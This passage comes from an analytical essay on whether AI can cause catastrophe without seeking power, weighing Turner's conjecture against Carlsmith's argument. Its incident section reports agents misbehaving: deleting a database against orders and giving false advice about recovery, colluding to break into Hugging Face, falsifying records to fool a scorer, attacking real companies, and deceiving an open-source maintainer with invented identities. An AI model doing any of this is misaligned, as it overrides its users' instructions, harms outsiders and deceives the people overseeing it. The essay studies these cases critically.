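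Another influenza virus could have escaped by accident in 2005. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts how test kits containing H2N2, a type to which nobody born since 1968 has immunity, were mistakenly sent to laboratories in 18 countries. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples. The mistake occurred in an ordinary shipment, the sort of task that people may soon hand to an AI.

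SARS could also have spread globally again after the 2003 epidemic, which reached about 30 countries. It escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004. In Beijing, a student who did not work with the virus caught it. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five others. Officials quarantined more than 700 people, and the outbreak ended after 11 known cases, including two earlier laboratory infections.

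The number of people a leak infects is a poor guide to how dangerous it could have been. In 2019 a vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant and released Brucella bacteria in its waste gas. More than 10,000 people tested positive, about a thousand times as many as in the Beijing outbreak, but the Beijing outbreak was more dangerous because brucellosis very rarely passes between people.

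### What AI systems do in laboratories

AI systems now design biological experiments that robots carry out. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory (an automated laboratory that customers run remotely) at the American company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a standard protein more cheaply without using living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software checked them, robots tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

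Over six months the system tested 29,527 different mixtures, though OpenAI's web page gives the number as more than 36,000. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous record. Nothing in these mixtures could reproduce, so a spill would have been minor.

People still controlled much of the physical process. They prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, staff bought those that were commercially available. The automatic check made sure that each design was scientifically valid and that the robots could execute it, which is not the same as checking for danger.

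AI developers are working to reduce the human role in lab work. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. The agents can change an experiment while it runs and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company wants its Claude models to direct robots with limited human intervention, although a spokesperson called human oversight essential for safety. Anthropic's head of life sciences said such automation was in "the very early innings".

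*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes the results so far as closed loops inside a bounded apparatus. The language model supplies plans, but the laboratory still needs reliable instruments and robots. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has obtained biological materials by itself or run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism. It identifies agents with broad research aims, outside tools and weak oversight as a greater concern.

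An unintended release could begin when an AI's records don't match what is physically in the laboratory. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) argues that agents need software that tracks and validates the physical state of an experiment, because otherwise they may act on flawed assumptions or crash the instruments. People make the same mistake, as when a student in Singapore caught SARS in 2003 from contaminated samples that he thought contained only West Nile virus.

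A check on the AI's instructions would not catch an error like that. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for AI agents that design DNA, runs a biosecurity check before any order to a cloud laboratory. If the check flags a design, the software rejects it and issues no protocol. This should help against dangerous designs, but it can't detect that a tube holding a harmless design is contaminated, that a filter has failed or that a parcel has the wrong label.

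Automation may also make laboratories safer. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found reports of 309 infections, of which 69% came from procedural errors and 7% from needles. Robots can't catch an infection from a needle or spread it outside the laboratory, and they don't skip steps because they are tired. But a robot may repeat a faulty procedure thousands of times if nobody notices, and people still handle the materials that go in and come out.

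### Two ways an AI could cause a release

In one hypothetical case, an AI runs a vaccine laboratory, and people have given it virus samples, robots and control of the equipment that sterilises waste. It shortens the sterilisation to save time, and live virus leaves the building. In a second case, another AI has no virus samples and gets some by giving a supplier false credentials, and then the same accident happens. The five questions can be used to distinguish the two cases.

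| Question | Careless release | Release after the AI obtained the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Did people grant the means? | Yes | Only the laboratory |
| Did the AI gain anything more? | No | Yes, the samples |
| Would the harm have happened without that gain? | Yes, as there was no gain | No |
| Did it seek the gain for its goal? | No | Yes |
| Did it resist correction? | Not if it reported the leak | It hid who was ordering |

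Only the careless release can be a counterexample to the conjecture, and it isn't one if the AI believed that the shorter sterilisation worked. The outbreak then came from an error, and Turner's claim doesn't cover errors. The critic has a better case if the AI's objective ignores whatever leaves the building, because shortening the sterilisation might then be part of its best policy.

An AI that planned ahead would have some reason not to do this, since an outbreak could close its laboratory. But the harm from a spreading disease comes late. In the growth example, fewer than 130 people have fallen ill by day 30. If the AI's goal was to finish a project that month, the epidemic would not hinder it.

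The outbreak would also have to be far worse than that of 1977 to count as a catastrophe in Turner's sense. (Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, have examined whether a pandemic could kill everyone.)

A careless release could become a case of power-seeking if the AI notices the leak and hides it to prevent staff from shutting the project down. If this delays health officials' response from day 30 to day 50, the total rises from about 280 cases to about 4,400. Roughly 94% of the cases would not have occurred without the AI's effort to keep control of its laboratory. Soviet officials also concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but their secrecy could not have multiplied the cases in this way because anthrax doesn't spread between people.

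The release after a deception supports Turner, because the harm depended on the virus samples the AI took. But a few samples are useful for very few goals, so they would hardly have raised the AI's power, averaged over many goals. The case is therefore awkward for defenders of Turner's view, since a rule against large gains in power might not have prevented the harm.

Cases in real laboratories will be less clear-cut. GPT-5 asked for ingredients and people chose to buy them, so the purchases were within what it had been granted. If an AI asked for a dangerous sample, was honest about the purpose and received it, the sample would also have been granted, and a later accident would count as a careless release. If the AI misled the staff, it would have gained influence that they had not knowingly given it.

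### Dangerous technology without a rogue AI

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it would speed up science, and some of the resulting discoveries could be enormously destructive. By superintelligence he means AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task and can act in the physical world. He thinks it matters much less whether people or machines wield the power these discoveries provide, so he does not consider an AI escaping control to be the basic danger.

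Nielsen's argument depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to use and could kill more than 90% of people. The vulnerable world hypothesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that such a technology exists. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligent AI for a deadly virus. A well-designed AI would refuse, but he expects somebody to build one that would comply, because armies and others will want systems without such limits and removing the limits is cheap.

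Nielsen's example is about deliberate misuse, but the argument also applies to accidents. If a laboratory has a one in 1,000 chance each year of releasing something disastrous, ten such laboratories have a combined chance of about 1% a year, and 500 have a chance of about 39%. An AI that made dangerous research easy would increase the risk by increasing the number of laboratories doing it, even if the AI never sought power and every laboratory was as careful as before.

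The disasters Nielsen describes can happen with an AI that does exactly what its user asks, so they do not refute Turner's conjecture, which is about what AIs with unaligned goals would do. But they do count against a conclusion that people might draw from the conjecture, that the world would be safe if AIs had no incentive to gain power.

In a postscript, Nielsen responds to readers who took him to mean that nobody should align AI. He says that keeping control of a superintelligence may well be helpful, but that control is not the same as safety. He also thinks that alignment research makes AI a more attractive product, and so speeds up the dangerous discoveries.

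He concedes that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. He considers the best objection to be that people could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic material and use AI to help with defence. He answers that AI may improve too quickly for institutions to keep up. This is possible, but he supports it only with historical analogies and gives no estimate.

He probably puts too little weight on whether people control the research. One of his examples is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Scientists who had been working towards them publicly explained the danger and gave up the work. They could stop because they controlled the research. If an AI were pursuing the same research for a goal of its own, people would have to discover this and then stop it.

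## What AI agents did in recorded incidents

Someone who invents a hypothetical case can decide whether the AI gains any power, but investigators of a real incident have to find out. Since 2025, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks) have deleted data and broken into computers, and some of the organisations running them have published detailed accounts. None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but they show what agents acquired while pursuing ordinary goals such as passing a test.

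### Destruction with access already granted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a network for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his live database anyway, which held records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It told him the deletion could not be undone, but he tried and got the data back. Replit apologised and separated its customers' test databases from their live ones.

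The agent already had access to the database and acquired nothing more before deleting it. Lemkin's order complicates the first of the five questions, because he had suspended the agent's authority to use that access. But there was still no gain in power to block. The agent's false advice about recovery could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it, though nobody has shown that the agent was trying to obstruct him. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why it acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

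Of the recorded incidents, this one is closest to the kind of case critics of the conjecture need. It was also plainly a blunder. Losing the database served no goal the agent is likely to have had, so Turner's claim about optimal policies doesn't cover it.

Developers now test for this kind of destruction. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report it published with that coding model in February 2026, gives the model a score of 0.88 for preserving a user's work and avoiding destructive commands, compared with 0.76 for the previous model. OpenAI had trained the newer model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. The training targeted carelessness but did not limit what the model could access. The score also gives little indication of how severe the remaining failures would be, and OpenAI has since released much stronger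 models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, which served as the answer. Most of the agents involved in the incident that followed were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it ran the test without its usual safeguards to see what the model could do.

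Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves came from that group. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI to investigate, together with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

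The agents gained extensive access that nobody had granted them. They reached the internet, collected other people's login credentials and ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Separately, agents gained administrator rights over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created there.

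Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not stop the attack. It realised only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI describes the attack roughly as an attempt to get the answers to the tasks, but within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of them. However, they thought that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

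Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason, and the model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two leading motives were often hard to separate. Still, their account explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

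The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not check how they obtained their answers, so they could have submitted the ones they had worked out and received full marks. An agent with the same goal and complete knowledge would still have cheated, but it would not have broken into Hugging Face. By the earlier test for separating errors from flawed goals, the cheating resulted from a flawed goal and the break-in resulted from an error.

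That puts the break-in outside Turner's claim. But the error made power more attractive to the agents. Many of them had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful there. An agent that does not know what it will need has a reason to collect access that would be useful for many purposes, which is close to the definition of power.

Turner also excluded disasters caused by many agents interacting. That exclusion fits separately built trading programs in a market better than it fits these agents, which were nearly all copies of one model, divided up the work and took assignments from coordinators.

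It is less clear whether the agents resisted correction. They put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contain small, successful tests of such falsification. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. Agents also evaded automated security checks, but they seldom wrote about hiding from people. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of them waited or noted on the board that they had lost access.

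The agents were harder to correct as a group than individually, because access could come back without any single agent defending it. OpenAI had discovered an earlier compromise of its package repository on 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents knocked the service offline. It replaced the system and erased the messages there. By 13 July, agents had administrator rights over the new system. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain those rights.

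### Breaches by agents that took real targets for a simulation

In response to the news from OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The task was again to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into another machine. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

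In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and the registry's security systems removed it about an hour later. The package ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude had not known the company existed, but the package sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

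To publish the package, Claude had needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It failed to find a free number, then tried several ways to get money for one, but none worked. It stopped trying to get money once it found an email provider that did not ask for a number.

In another run, an unreleased research model failed to reach the target it was supposed to attack, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to an account unconnected with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

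The question about granted power is hard to answer for these incidents. The testers had asked Claude to break into something and had set no limits on where it could look. They had not meant it to touch real companies, so the access it gained went beyond what they had granted. Claude mostly believed this access was allowed, because the instructions had misled it. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the research model, which stopped, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after the evidence had changed. Mythos 5 had even reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, before it persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake.

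OpenAI judged its own agents more severely, concluding that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The harsher judgment is reasonable, since many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and attacked it anyway.

### Deception of people outside a test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a further case while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never did.

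In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm in the outside world.

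The agent's internet access was authorized, so the first things it acquired beyond its authorization were false identities, which it acquired to try to influence a person. It also left behind accounts with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used those accounts.

AISI attributes this behavior to persistence on a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but in others they behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it cannot tell how far they understood that the people they were deceiving were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing firm disclosed further cases on the same day, and that some attempts in the two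 firms' disclosures succeeded.

The table gives the answers to the five questions for each incident.

| Incident | Did people grant the means? | Gain beyond the grant | Same harm without the gain? | Did the gain serve the goal? | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Access yes, permission no | None | Yes | No gain | Ignored an order, gave false advice about recovery |
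| Hugging Face attack | No | Internet access, credentials, administrator rights | No | Yes | Evaded automated checks, rarely tried to evade people |
| Package on 15 computers | No, but the agent thought so | A public account, a company's credentials | No | Yes | None reported |
| Anthropic's other breaches | No, but the agents thought so | Access to two organisations | No | Yes | None reported, and one agent stopped by itself |
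| AISI's most serious case | Internet access only | False identities | No harm found | Yes | Hid its activity from outsiders |

The answers about necessity are less decisive than they look. When the harm is a break-in, the harm and the gain in access are the same event, so blocking the gain necessarily prevents the harm. The question is more informative about the damage at the security company. Claude needed the credentials to go further into the company's systems, but it obtained them by luck and only then used them.

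### Whether access for one task counts as power-seeking

In every incident except the deletion, the agent acquired access that nobody had meant it to have, because the access seemed useful for its task. On one reading, this undermines the idea that an AI could be reckless without seeking power, because an agent that ignores whatever its objective leaves out will also ignore the limits on its access and take more when it gets stuck.

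On the other reading, the agents sought only what one task required, and calling this power-seeking stretches the term. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish fulfilled by means nobody wanted. Anthropic reports that Claude kept working on its assigned task throughout and never tried to copy itself elsewhere. A database with a few hundred rows would also add very little to an agent's power, measured as its average ability to achieve many possible goals.

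Turner's conjecture is about power as a means to something else, so an agent that takes over a server to pass a test is doing what he described, on a small scale. An agent can therefore be seeking power even when its actions are tied to a task. The task-bound reading holds only if the access was useful for little else, or if the agents gave it up when the task was over.

Neither holds for the Hugging Face attack. Administrator rights are useful for almost anything done on a computer, and 66 of the 100 agents in METR's sample showed an interest in infrastructure or credentials that went beyond the immediate problem. Some wrote about improving the group's general capabilities. Agents whose runs were about to end passed their notes to others, and some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help only other agents. An agent seeking only what its own task needed would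 have had no reason to do either.

The attack also fits Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking fairly well. The agents' efforts were active, OpenAI had not intended them, and they arose from a flawed aim, to get a pass by any available means. The part about maintaining power fits less well, because individual agents did little to keep the power they had, although they left enough behind for others to recover it.

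The task-bound reading is stronger for Anthropic's breaches. Trying to publish one package led Claude, step by step, to seek money, a resource useful for almost any goal, much as the theory of instrumental goals would predict. But Claude wanted only enough to pay for a phone number, and it dropped the idea once a free route appeared. A mistaken belief about what the testers had allowed also differs from an objective that disregards their limits. AISI's case falls somewhere between such a belief and such an objective, depending on whether the agent knew that the maintainer was a real person.

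The incidents are also relevant to the critics' best hypothetical agents, whose goals end early. The agents in these tests had such goals, each with a single task and a limited budget, and they still sought power. An agent whose goal ends early may have no reason to keep power but still have a reason to gain it.

Training may have made this more likely. In one earlier training run that OpenAI reviewed, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice website. The website had no setting for the time, so the agent took full administrative control of its machine to change the time, and it was rewarded for succeeding. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during part of the research model's training. A habit learned this way would still count as power-seeking under the five questions.

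### How representative the incidents are

The published cases probably exaggerate how often careless agents gain power. Nearly all of them come from tests that asked an AI to break into something, and an agent looking for ways into computers will find some that it was not supposed to use. An agent that tidies files or manages a database has fewer chances to gain access this way and more chances to destroy something it has permission to change. A deletion like Lemkin's also rarely leads to an outside investigation with hundreds of transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. That list combines different kinds of misconduct, so it can't show what share of careless harm involves a gain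 in power.

The rates vary with the setting. Anthropic found breaches in about one run in 23,500, and AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. These figures are hard to compare because AISI gave every agent an open connection, while most of Anthropic's tests had none. Likewise, more than 90% of the agents already active on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, but the board's users were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI had launched.

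Ordinary safeguards also make a large difference. After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is OpenAI's own figure, but it suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the testing conditions. It does not show what an agent would do if it could not complete its task while following those instructions.

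The evidence about motive may be biased. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying and sometimes made that agent's conduct sound more innocent than it was. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators noticed no outright lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. If the analysis was biased in the agents' favor, the published figures may understate how interested the agents were in power.

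## Whether harm without power-seeking can grow to a catastrophe

People could repair or absorb the damage from the recorded incidents. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the same of damage from any AI that does not seek power, even a very capable one. He accepts that such an AI could do a lot of harm but doubts that the harm would become existential, meaning that it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. His argument has three steps.

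1. The power the AI already has limits the harm it can do.
2. The AI does not try to keep that power when people try to stop it.
3. People would therefore probably notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

As in his contrast with nuclear contamination, only a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

Carlsmith finds it "much harder to see" why people would fail against an AI that doesn't seek power. This is weaker than saying that they could not fail, so to refute it a critic needs exceptions that are reasonably likely, not just imaginable.

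### Large grants of power and fast harm

The argument relies on two separate limits, the AI's power and the time people take to stop it. For harm that builds up steadily, they combine in a simple way:

harm = the smaller of M and d × t

M is the most damage the AI could do with the power people gave it, d is the damage it does each hour, and t is the number of hours before people stop it. A small M or a small d × t can be enough to keep the harm small. For example, an AI that controls a national grid does little harm if engineers take over within a minute. An AI that controls only a thermostat also does little harm, even if nobody watches it.

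The formula also shows how hard it is to do enormous damage quickly. The world economy produces roughly $110 trillion a year, or about $12.5 billion an hour. An AI that halted all of it would need more than three days to cost the world $1 trillion. To do that much damage within hours, it would have to destroy property or kill people, not just interrupt work.

An AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, but that could include starting a nuclear war if a government gave it full control of the country's nuclear missiles. Many modest grants of power can also add up to a large one if they go to copies of the same model, because the copies share their flaws. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that an AI that errs less often than the people it replaces could still do more harm if it runs interconnected systems, where one failure can bring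 down everything at once.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024, the American security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The firm withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion. People were too slow to prevent the damage, but they stopped it from growing and then undid most of it.

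Giving an AI great power therefore weakens Carlsmith's argument but doesn't defeat it, as long as people have time to step in. Speed also only weakens the argument if the AI has been given little power. Knight Capital's program acted faster than the firm's staff could respond, but it could lose only the firm's money. Great power and speed together do defeat the argument. If the AI with the missiles fired them because of a flaw in its objective, nobody could correct the problem in the half hour before they landed. Whether the argument holds thus depends partly on what people choose to put under an AI's control, which the AI's goals don't determine.

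### Whether people would stop an AI that lets them

By definition, an AI that doesn't seek power lets people stop it, but it doesn't follow that they would act in time.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor was wrong. The pilots pulled the nose up more than 20 times, and the software kept pushing it down until the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The software was only following a rule, but it obstructed the pilots as effectively as a system trying to keep control would have. Regulators then issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying. Just over four months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and within days authorities had grounded the aircraft worldwide.

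Carlsmith cites these crashes to show that companies have strong reasons to avoid accidents. They cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. They also show how people often correct dangerous technology only after a second disaster. Correcting it that late is good enough when each disaster is the size of a plane crash, but not when the first failure could be existential. Carlsmith argues that power-seeking AI leaves much less room for trial and error, and the argument applies just as well to a careless AI with enough power.

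People may also be slow to notice that AI is causing harm. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to realise that its own agents were probably responsible, although the agents had rarely tried to hide from people. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could lose their agency, the capacity to set and pursue their own goals, without a clear, dramatic moment to notice. The loss might feel like convenience, as decisions became easier, until AI had shaped all their options. By then, people might depend on the AI too heavily to switch it off, even if it didn't try to stop them. However, slow harm also gives people years to change their minds.

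One kind of harm can weaken people's response to another. Bales describes a "polycrisis" in which AI causes several harms at once, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment, and together they do far more damage than they would separately. For example, if disinformation had led people to distrust reliable sources, health officials would find it harder to contain an outbreak. Bales assumes that no AI is an insatiable agent like the paperclip maximiser, and he claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. A polycrisis would be a problem for Carlsmith, whose argument relies on people being able to respond, but it would not refute Turner's conjecture, which does not cover disasters caused by many AIs together.

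### Damage that continues after people stop the AI

Some damage, such as the death of a sea, remains after the AI that caused it is stopped. Permanence alone does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, because permanent damage can still be limited, as when a species dies out. But permanent damage weakens the argument more the longer it stays hidden. If harm becomes visible only years after an AI has caused it, those years count towards t in the formula, however quickly people act once they know. CFCs were on the market for more than 40 years before anyone warned about the ozone layer. A critic would need an example with a similar delay and far worse effects, which is a demanding requirement, though not an impossible one.

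Hazards that spread unaided are more serious, because neither limit in the formula applies to them. The hardest example comes from Carlsmith, who compares power-seeking AI with an engineered virus to explain why it is so dangerous. A virus becomes harder to contain as it spreads, he notes, whereas the harm from a collapsed bridge stays where it is. If a virus had a significant chance of killing nearly everyone, he writes, its storage facility should be able to withstand a nuclear attack. He finds the safety record of the highest-security laboratories far from comforting.

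Suppose that an AI runs the storage facility and carelessly lets the virus out. The AI has little power and would let anyone switch it off, but that would not stop the virus. If such a virus existed, Carlsmith's argument would fail for any AI in a position to release it. For the pathogens that laboratories actually hold, the argument is weaker than it looks but does not fail completely, because health officials might still contain the outbreak.

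### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND examined whether such a virus could exist, among other questions. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate to kill every human being. They did not count a collapse of society as extinction. The study covered only whether an AI could cause extinction and did not consider whether it would try.

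They found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and dispersed. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

The team could not rule out pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The survival rate would have to be no more than about six in ten million to leave fewer than 5,000 people. He thinks a combination of engineered pathogens could be nearly that lethal, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them by other means.

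A standard model of epidemics supports him. An outbreak stops when it runs short of people to infect, so some people never catch the disease. In a population where everyone mixes freely, the share s that escapes infection satisfies

s = e^(−R(1 − s))

where R is the average number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 2, about 20% of people escape. If R is 5, about 0.7% do, which is 57 million people worldwide. Even with an R of 10, more contagious than most influenza by far, some 370,000 people would escape, and more would if they kept apart. So a hazard that merely spreads tends to leave survivors even if it kills everyone it infects.

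The team thought climate change might be an exception to its hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would be enough to kill everyone, but that figure may be too low. On a rough calculation, 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases, would eventually warm the Earth by about 5 °C, which people could probably survive near the poles. Making even that much would take 300 years at the peak rate of CFC production.

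According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes RAND's report at length, an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to work with key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

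Vermeer concludes that an AI without all four would fail, and that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident".

The requirement that an AI have extinction as its objective is too strict. A paperclip maximiser has no such objective, but it would have a reason to pursue survivors who might interfere with it. The team's evidence shows only that killing everyone takes a sustained effort, and any goal that gave an AI a reason to make that effort would be enough. In practice this supports Turner, because an AI might be given control of chemical plants as part of its job, but nobody would knowingly authorise it to deceive them and hunt down survivors.

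The team studied deliberate campaigns, so its conclusion about accidents is an inference, though a good one for any disaster that needs follow-up. If a determined AI would struggle to reach isolated islands, an escaped virus is unlikely to reach them all by chance.

However, RAND's own report warns that the survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could remain high. Extinction could then happen without intent at any stage, if an AI's error killed most people and a natural disaster killed the rest long afterwards. How likely this is depends on how quickly the survivors recover. If 820,000 people increased by 1% a year, there would be about 16 million after 300 years, and a single local disaster could no longer kill them all.

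Other critics think RAND used the wrong threshold. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of such risks, points out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with a population of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that took control in this way could cause extinction at any later time and by any method. The group also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

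These are fair criticisms of RAND's reassurance about hostile AI, but they give little support to the case against Turner's conjecture. The Dutch surrendered because they expected more bombing if they fought on. Surrendering would not stop a blackout or an escaped virus, so people would not have that reason to give up control. A few thousand deaths might be enough for an AI that wanted control to get it, but an AI that only made mistakes would have to destroy nearly everything before people lost control for good.

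### Which cases reach which threshold

People who disagree about catastrophe are often talking about different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Carlsmith's argument uses two thresholds. He counts power-seeking as high-impact if it causes more than about $1 trillion of damage in total, then asks whether it would go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

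The table gives rough judgements for cases in which an AI gains no power beyond what people gave it.

| Threshold | Environmental damage | Error in a critical system | Released hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | Plausible, probably over years | Plausible through nuclear war | Plausible |
| $1 trillion of damage | Plausible | Plausible through war or a very long blackout | Plausible |
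| Collapse of civilisation | Possible with control of a huge industry | Possible through a large nuclear war | Possible with an exceptionally deadly pathogen |
| Extinction | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely, but hard to rule out |
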